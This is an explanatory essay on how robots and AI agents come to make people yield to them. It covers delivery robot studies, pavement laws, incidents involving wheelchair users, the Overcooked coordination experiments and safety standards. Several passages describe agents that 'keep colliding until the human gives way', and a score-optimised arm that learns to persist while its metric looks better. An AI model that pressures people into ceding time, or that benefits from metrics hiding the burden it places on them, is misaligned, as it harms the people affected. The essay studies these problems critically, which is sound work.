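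Participants read either that the robot was programmed to be submissive and would give priority to humans, or that it was dominant and would not always do so. They then watched two encounters filmed from a first-person view. In the first, the robot said nothing. In the second, it either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or ordered "Let me go first!", and added that the food would get cold. Participants chose whether to let the robot go first, then saw what it did. If it took the lift, they had to wait 30 seconds before continuing.

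When the robot said nothing, between 34% and 48% of each group chose to let it go first. The table shows how many did so when it spoke.

| What people expected, and what the robot then did | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Expected it to be assertive, and it went first | 83% | 65% |
| Expected it to wait, and it waited | 68% | 50% |
| Expected it to wait, but it went first | 62% | 56% |

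Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reported in an article on robot etiquette that interactions were "more effective" when people expected an assertive robot and it asked politely and went first. But Babel and colleagues measured effectiveness by how many people agreed to let the robot go first. The robot got the lift sooner while the person waited, and they did not measure whether the two saved time overall.

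Politeness alone explains less of the result than Nesta's summary might suggest. People rated the polite robot as more acceptable, but within each row of the table the difference between a request and a command was not statistically significant. The 83% was also not significantly higher than the 68% who agreed when they expected the robot to wait and it did. The effect of speaking is uncertain because the silent encounter always came first, so people may have been more willing the second time partly because they had already seen the situation.

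Expectations seem to have mattered more. People chose before they saw what the robot would do in the second encounter, so the last two rows differ only in what it had done in the first. Those who had read that the robot would wait, but had then seen it take the lift, were no more willing to let it go first the next time, so one experience of an assertive robot was apparently not enough to change their minds.

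People accepted the robot less when it went first, especially if they had chosen to go first themselves. Babel and colleagues suggest that over many encounters people might come to see that giving a robot priority is better for everyone. That may be true of a robot carrying urgent medicine, but a person carrying shopping probably doesn't benefit from giving way to a robot that is delivering someone else's dinner.

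### What the law requires

Several American states have written the expectation that robots should wait into law. *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a section of the Florida Statutes, gives a delivery robot on the pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them. Texas statutes require it to yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians, and not to obstruct them unreasonably. *Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach* (2022), from the Georgia Code, also requires the operator to yield to pedestrians, and requires the robot to make a sound when it comes within six feet of them. The sound may prompt people to move aside even though they have the right of way.

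These laws don't apply in England, but they provide a standard for judging what Reeves and colleagues filmed. Under Florida's rule, the robot should have waited by the bin until the buggy had passed, and the group of three should not have had to go round a robot that was driving at them. An operator might argue that a robot has yielded when it brakes on a narrow pavement. The duty not to interfere matters here because people may still be unable to get past.

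People in American cities describe similar encounters. In June 2026, MyJoyOnline quoted John Roberts, a Chicago resident who had to dodge a robot while walking with his family. He said people often step into the street to avoid the robots. Roberts is campaigning to suspend the robots, so he has reason to stress the problems. Starship's European operations director, Danny Pass, replied in the same report that the robots are polite and careful and have "slotted into everyday life". Most people in the English recordings paid the robots little obvious attention, which partly supports Pass, but the robots fitted in partly because pedestrians made room for them.

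Complaints about delivery robots are more common than field counts of incidents. Policy Options describes a five-day study on Northern Arizona University's campus in 2021, which recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and another 60 encounters of moderate risk, with the robots mostly to blame.

A duty to yield also lets people hold a robot up on purpose. Pennsylvania requires delivery robots to yield to all pedestrians in pedestrian areas, according to a summary by Yeadon Borough, a local authority there. On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for disorderly conduct after she blocked an Uber Eats robot. She was protesting against human couriers losing work, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). Sottile (2026), in *This retired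 professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, writes that she had made a habit of standing in front of the robots. Like the drivers who cut in front of Waymos, Marvin relied on the robot giving way, but she was not trying to get anywhere sooner.

### People who cannot step aside

The right of way matters most to people who can't easily get out of a robot's path. In September 2025, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics blocked a mobility scooter user in West Hollywood, California. According to Failure First, a website that lists such incidents, the pavement was too narrow and the kerb too high for a detour into the street, and a video of the encounter got more than 20 million views. That December, the company's co-founder, Burk Chun, told Fortune (2025), "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do". She said engineers should put people's comfort ahead of the robot's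 efficiency.

Similar problems continued in 2026. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline that he had seen a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots blocking the way. The council was considering a temporary ban. At the end of August, robots from another company, Coco, clogged a pavement in Chicago. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several had changed route at once as they left their station, and that Coco apologised. The woman who filmed them was out for a run, but someone in a wheelchair might have had to turn back.

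Older accounts show that a robot can still block a pedestrian after it stops. Girma (2020), a deafblind disability rights lawyer, describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was. Policy Options describes how a robot in Pittsburgh in 2019 kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement after she crossed a busy junction, leaving her in the road. To let these pedestrians pass, a robot would have to back away or pull in to one side, as the waste-sorting arms did once their operators had demonstrated how to retreat.

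In April 2026, Coco announced that data from its delivery robots will go to BlindSquare, an app that tells blind pedestrians about hazards on the pavement (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). This may make some journeys safer, but the pedestrian still has to change course.

These incidents don't show how often robots obstruct disabled people, because they are only the ones that reached the news. The English street study doesn't show this either. Reeves and colleagues point out that neither of the researchers who filmed it was disabled, and call for studies that pay more attention to disabled people. Such studies would also need to follow people rather than robots, because a wheelchair user who has been stuck behind a robot once may take another route the next day, where a camera following the robot won't record her.

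## Whether it is acceptable for a robot to train people to yield

If a wheelchair user takes another street to avoid a delivery robot, the operator records a punctual delivery and no incident, but not her detour. Bansal and colleagues had a similar worry about the fixed behaviour of their robot arms. It is unclear whether people should have to adapt to a robot, and whether its makers would notice if they did.

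### What the person loses

The simplest objection is that the person bears the delay. At the workbench, the worker loses 3 seconds each time she waits for the arm. If they both reach for the same spot 500 times in a shift, she spends 25 minutes waiting. A defender can answer that one of them has to wait, and that her employer loses output whichever one is idle. That is a fair reply if she is paid by the hour and her targets allow for the delay. If she is paid by the piece, she loses earnings so that the arm can keep moving. A pedestrian who waits for a delivery robot to pass with someone else's order gets nothing in return.

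Someone who learns to give way to a robot has not agreed to that rule. People follow many rules they never agreed to, such as the order for leaving a four-way stop, but those rules are public and bind everyone, and a driver who thinks one is unfair knows whom to complain to. A worker who has learned a rule from a robot arm's movements may not realise that an engineer could change it. Employers can largely answer this objection by consulting workers before choosing how the robot behaves. Nobody can consult every passer-by, which is a good reason for legislators to set the rule for robots on pavements.

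A habit of keeping clear protects only the people who have it. Suppose ten people work near a robot arm, and each reaches into its path 20 times a day, triggering a safety stop each time. Nine of them learn to keep clear, and a newcomer replaces the tenth. Stops fall from 200 a day to 20, although the arm is as dangerous as before to anyone who reaches into its path. A manager who sees only the total might decide the arm can safely run faster. The newcomer is at risk, and so is an experienced colleague who is distracted. The usual answer is that employers can train new staff, and that the safety stop protects everyone else. This is true as long as the stop works and nobody relaxes it because it is seldom triggered.

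Habits can also outlast the behaviour that produced them. A worker who knows that the arm always empties the left-hand tray first will reach into the right-hand one, but a software update could reverse the order overnight. Employers can announce updates, whereas a robot that learns from people may keep changing without notice. An outdated habit of yielding is also safer than an outdated habit of going first. If the worker and the arm both wait, they lose a few seconds, but if both go first, they may collide.

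### What a robot gains by insisting

A robot that behaves consistently is easy to anticipate, as the naive robot in the diamond game was. This is a reason to fix a robot's behaviour, but not to make the person do all the waiting. An arm that always waits, or one that goes on every other trial whatever the person does, is as consistent as an arm that always goes.

The team may also finish sooner, as it did with the fixed robot at the gift-wrapping table and the assertive one in the pick-and-place pilot. But a better-designed robot might give way and lose less time than the considerate robots in those experiments. At the workbench, the combined time is the same whoever goes first, so speed is no reason to favour the arm.

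Crowds provide a better argument for insisting. Suppose a robot needs a clear gap of T seconds to cross a stream of people, who arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and never make room for it. Its average wait for the gap to begin, in seconds, is

(e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T

If the robot needs 5 seconds, it waits about 1.5 seconds when one person passes every ten seconds, and 17 seconds when one passes every two seconds. The wait rises to well over two minutes when one person passes every second, and to about three hours when two do.

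If the robot insisted on crossing, the crowd would lose far less time than the robot loses by waiting. With one person arriving each second, about five people would each pause for 2.5 seconds on average, or 12.5 seconds in all, compared with the robot's 142. Making the robot wait is worthwhile only if a second of a person's time is worth more than about 11 seconds of the robot's. Real pedestrians often make room for each other, so the robot would rarely be stuck for so long. The calculation also supports only an occasional crossing, after a long wait and with a warning, and doesn't justify pushing past one person in an empty corridor.

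Some errands deserve priority. Drivers make way for an ambulance because someone's life may depend on it, and they know from the siren when the trip is urgent. A hospital robot with fixed behaviour would claim the same priority whether it was carrying blood or returning empty. The hospital could reserve priority for urgent loads and mark them with a light, but staff would need to be able to trust the light. If every delivery company claimed urgency, as the robot at the lift did when it said the food would get cold, people would soon stop believing any of them.

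### When people's adaptation improves the score

Engineers may train people to yield by accident, even when they want to avoid it, because a robot can appear to perform well when people yield to it. For example, they might choose between two workbench arms by comparing how long each takes over ten trials.

| | Arm that always goes | Arm that always waits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated partner who always reaches | 140 s | 70 s |
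| Person who learns to wait after one clash | 50 s | 70 s |

The assertive arm does worse than the waiting arm in simulation but better with a person, and its lead grows in a longer test. Over 100 trials with the person, it takes 410 seconds, compared with 700 for the waiting arm, and still clashes only once. A penalty for clashes would change the result only if it added more than 290 seconds for that clash. If a program adjusted the arm's behaviour to improve this score, the arm could learn to persist until people gave way, although nobody had asked for that.

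A similar difference between simulated and real partners appeared in a cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each three-onion soup they cook and serve. The researchers compared three kinds of artificial player, or agent. One had learned by playing with copies of itself, another with a varied group of agents, and the third with a model that imitated recordings of people.

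In simulation, the researchers paired each agent with another imitation model, built from separate recordings. The two agents trained without human data did far worse than the one trained with it. Sixty people then played online in five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with human data again scored significantly higher overall than the other two (p = 0.01 and p < 0.01). It outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two, but its advantage was smaller than in simulation.

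Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the gap by working out how to get the agents to perform well, which the simulated partner could not do. Their observations of play fit this. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data acted as if everyone would go round in one direction. They would bump into people who went the other way and "keep colliding until the human gives way". In a cramped kitchen, these agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

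The gap could also have narrowed because the best agent did worse. It acted as if its partner would behave like the imitation model, which predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the simulated partner. Its advantage would therefore probably have shrunk even if nobody had adapted. The published scores are averages over whole games, so they can't be used to separate the two explanations. Comparing the start of each game with the end would help. If adaptation explains the result, the gap should be widest at the start, and people should do a growing share of the stepping aside as the game goes on.

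The agent trained with human data did not always give way either, and it could still score well. When carrying a plate to collect soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way, but it tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

Later work has confirmed that agents trained only with copies of themselves make poor partners. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports that people scored significantly higher with a newer kind of agent in every kitchen except one, and that most people preferred it. The exception was a kitchen where the two cooks can't collide, which fits the idea that getting in people's way was part of the problem. But that kitchen also differs from the others in that neither cook can serve a dish alone.

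### Measuring the person's share

A team's score can stay steady even when each side's behaviour changes. In the data from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved at the cooking game over repeated rounds, while people paired with an agent did not. The agent could do most of the work alone, so any learning by its partner would not have shown in the score. People working with the agent seemed to prefer delivering dishes over filling pots, but this was visible only in separate counts for the person and the agent, not in the score.

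Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, warn that people may compensate for an idle or unresponsive agent, which then gets credit for the team's result. They propose counting how often one player's action enables a useful action by the other. For example, putting an onion on the counter counts if the other player picks it up and cooks it, but passing the same onion back and forth does not. When they tested leading agents with people, they found little of this cooperation, and a high score did not necessarily mean more of it. In preliminary experiments, rewarding this cooperation during training increased it without lowering the score.

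This measure would detect an agent that never accepts help, but not one that makes people stand aside. It counts only actions involving an object that one player leaves for the other, so it doesn't count a person stepping out of a doorway to let the agent through.

Another approach is to ask people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play one short game with each of six agents and then rate statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way". This is easy to do and directly relevant, but the answers may mislead once people have adapted, because someone who has learned to keep clear of the agent could truthfully report that it hardly ever gets in her way.

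Some tests of robot behaviour leave out how people would react to it. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), researchers altered a robot's movements in existing recordings and asked viewers to judge the new videos. The researchers left the people in the videos moving as before because they couldn't predict how those people would have responded. Viewers could therefore judge whether the new movements looked better, but not whether they would have made anyone yield.

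Sagheb and colleagues mention several ways to measure a robot's effect on people, including removing the robot to see whether their behaviour changes. This is useful for an arm that has always ignored people, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. If a person still avoids the contested spot when the arm is switched off, they have plainly formed a habit.

Better measurement matters more as training becomes more realistic, because an agent trained with partners who adapt could learn that holding out works. The imitation model in the 2019 study never adapted, so an agent trained with it could not learn this. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) remove that limitation by first training simulated partners to adapt to several agents with fixed behaviour, then training a new agent with those partners. They argue that an agent that treats people as unchanging may change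 their behaviour as a side effect, so that the pair never settles on a shared plan. In a study with 25 people, the new agent succeeded more often than earlier ones, and people found it more responsive.

The NestRL agents learned to wait as well as to take the initiative. But the agent and its partner share one reward, so the agent's reward doesn't depend on which of them gives way, and training with partners that have learned to accommodate fixed agents would tend to teach it to keep to its own plan. Counting how often each of them changed plans would show whether this happens.

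### Where influence becomes manipulation

Influence is too common to be wrong in itself; even a parked van affects where people walk. Philosophers generally use "manipulation" for influence that works in an objectionable way, though they disagree about what makes it objectionable. Some think it bypasses a person's reasoning, while others think it tricks her into a mistaken belief or emotion. Still others include pressure that falls short of a threat, such as making someone feel guilty. Many also expect the manipulator to have a purpose, and often to hide it.

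A program's purpose is hard to establish, so AI researchers often look at what it changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only within limits on how far it may shift her preferences and beliefs. Other limits would cover conflicts between her current wants and her long-term values, and changes in what she cares about. The limits would reflect her own wishes about how the system may change her.

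By most of these standards, an arm that merely doesn't respond to people does not manipulate them. A person who learns that it won't stop has a true belief, and she reasons correctly when she decides to wait. Nothing about the arm's behaviour is hidden from her, and her goal is still to finish her work quickly. The arm comes closest to manipulation through pressure, because she gives way to avoid a clash. If she does so because she fears injury, the pressure is severe, even though the arm has no intentions. A strict limit on how far a robot may change people's beliefs would be the wrong remedy, since it would penalise the arm for having behaviour that is easy to learn.

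A robot arm's behaviour can be unfair to people without being manipulative. The people who choose its program can have intentions even if the arm has none. An engineer who never thought about yielding did not mean to cause it. But if a company sees workers give way in its tests and keeps the program because the arm is faster, it has chosen that outcome.

Manipulation is easier to prove when information is hidden from people. The car that kept drivers unsure whether it would avoid them came closer to tricking them, because it kept its influence by stopping them from learning what it would do. A company can also exploit a mistake it did not plan to cause. If it installs a considerate robot arm, notices that workers still wait for it out of habit, and says nothing, it benefits from a belief it knows to be false.

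Whether it is acceptable for a robot to influence people depends on more than the technique it uses. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions show what they want. A robot could use this information to help someone by fetching the right tool, or to compete with them by reaching the goal first. Even deliberately training people can benefit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes teaching people to express their preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do, so that it learns more accurately what they want. People adapt to the machine, but the training is meant to leave their underlying goals unchanged.

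### Sharing the delay

The simplest remedy is to report the person's time and the robot's time separately, with separate results for newcomers. But reporting a delay doesn't reduce it, so someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

Engineers might try to build that decision into the arm's score, where lower is better, by adding the person's time multiplied by a weight w. The arm would then score 4 + 7w for going first and 7 + 4w for waiting. If w is below 1, the arm does best to go first every time once she has learned to wait. If w is above 1, it does best to wait every time. Changing the weight therefore only changes which side does all the waiting. To share the delay, the engineers would need a limit, such as a rule that neither side may wait on more than six trials out of ten.

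Taking turns would meet such a limit. If the arm goes first on every other trial and the person knows the pattern, each spends 55 seconds over ten trials. But if she only counts how often the arm goes first, she learns that it does so half the time, well above the 30% at which waiting becomes her best response. She then waits on every trial, so neither of them moves when it is the arm's turn to wait, and she spends 70 seconds, no less than if the arm always went first.

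A light showing whose turn it is would solve this problem, and newcomers could read it too. Che and colleagues' vibrating device worked similarly, and people using it nearly always took their turn when they had priority. However, the rule behind the signal must also be fair, because a light that always gave the arm priority would just teach people to yield faster. Strict turns can also be unfair when one side is carrying a heavy load, so the arm should be able to give up its turn.

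### What the safety rules cover

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, one for robots and one for the workplaces that use them, and both were updated in 2025. According to The Robot Report, the revision includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. These requirements cover stopping the robot when someone enters its space, slowing it to keep a safe distance, and limiting the force of any contact. ANSI, the American standards body, also lists a new test for the maximum force of some robots, and requirements for cybersecurity.

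These measures protect people from injury, whatever their habits. They don't settle how much people and robots each wait, and they may give employers a reason to welcome learned yielding, because a robot arm that has to slow down whenever someone comes near works fastest when people have learned to stay away. A worker could make the arm yield by reaching towards it, but she might not know that or might not want to try.

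The standard also leaves out most of the robots that people meet in public. According to ISO (2025), the part on workplaces does not apply to service robots or to places open to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Delivery robots and robotaxis therefore fall under other rules, such as the state laws that require delivery robots to yield to pedestrians.

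The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closer to addressing the problem, but it doesn't apply until 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent foreseeable human errors from leading to dangerous situations, so they can't rely on people having learned to keep clear. This answers much of the objection about newcomers and distracted colleagues. Self-driving machines must either work in a protected zone or detect people nearby, and some may have to do both.

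The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort and psychological stress to the minimum possible, partly by "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". A person who has to wait for an arm in every cycle could argue that the arm is setting her pace. This is the closest the regulation comes to addressing learned yielding, but it sets no limit on waiting and doesn't say who should go first. The requirement refers to the operator, so it may not help a colleague who is only walking past.

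Under another clause, machines whose behaviour is designed to evolve should, where relevant, respond appropriately to people and tell them what the machine is about to do. The clause appears not to cover an arm that always runs the same program and so leaves all the adapting to people.

The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add further AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but these may not help either. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to improve performance or efficiency do not count, so a planner that saves time by getting people to wait would probably be excluded, unless its failure could endanger someone.

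Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the gap this leaves. They imagine an experienced forklift driver whose new vehicle brakes automatically for people, until it fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. They argue that responsibility for such risks should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. They are concerned with accidents, but the same principle could apply to lost time. An employer could record how long each worker waits for the robots and lower her targets accordingly.
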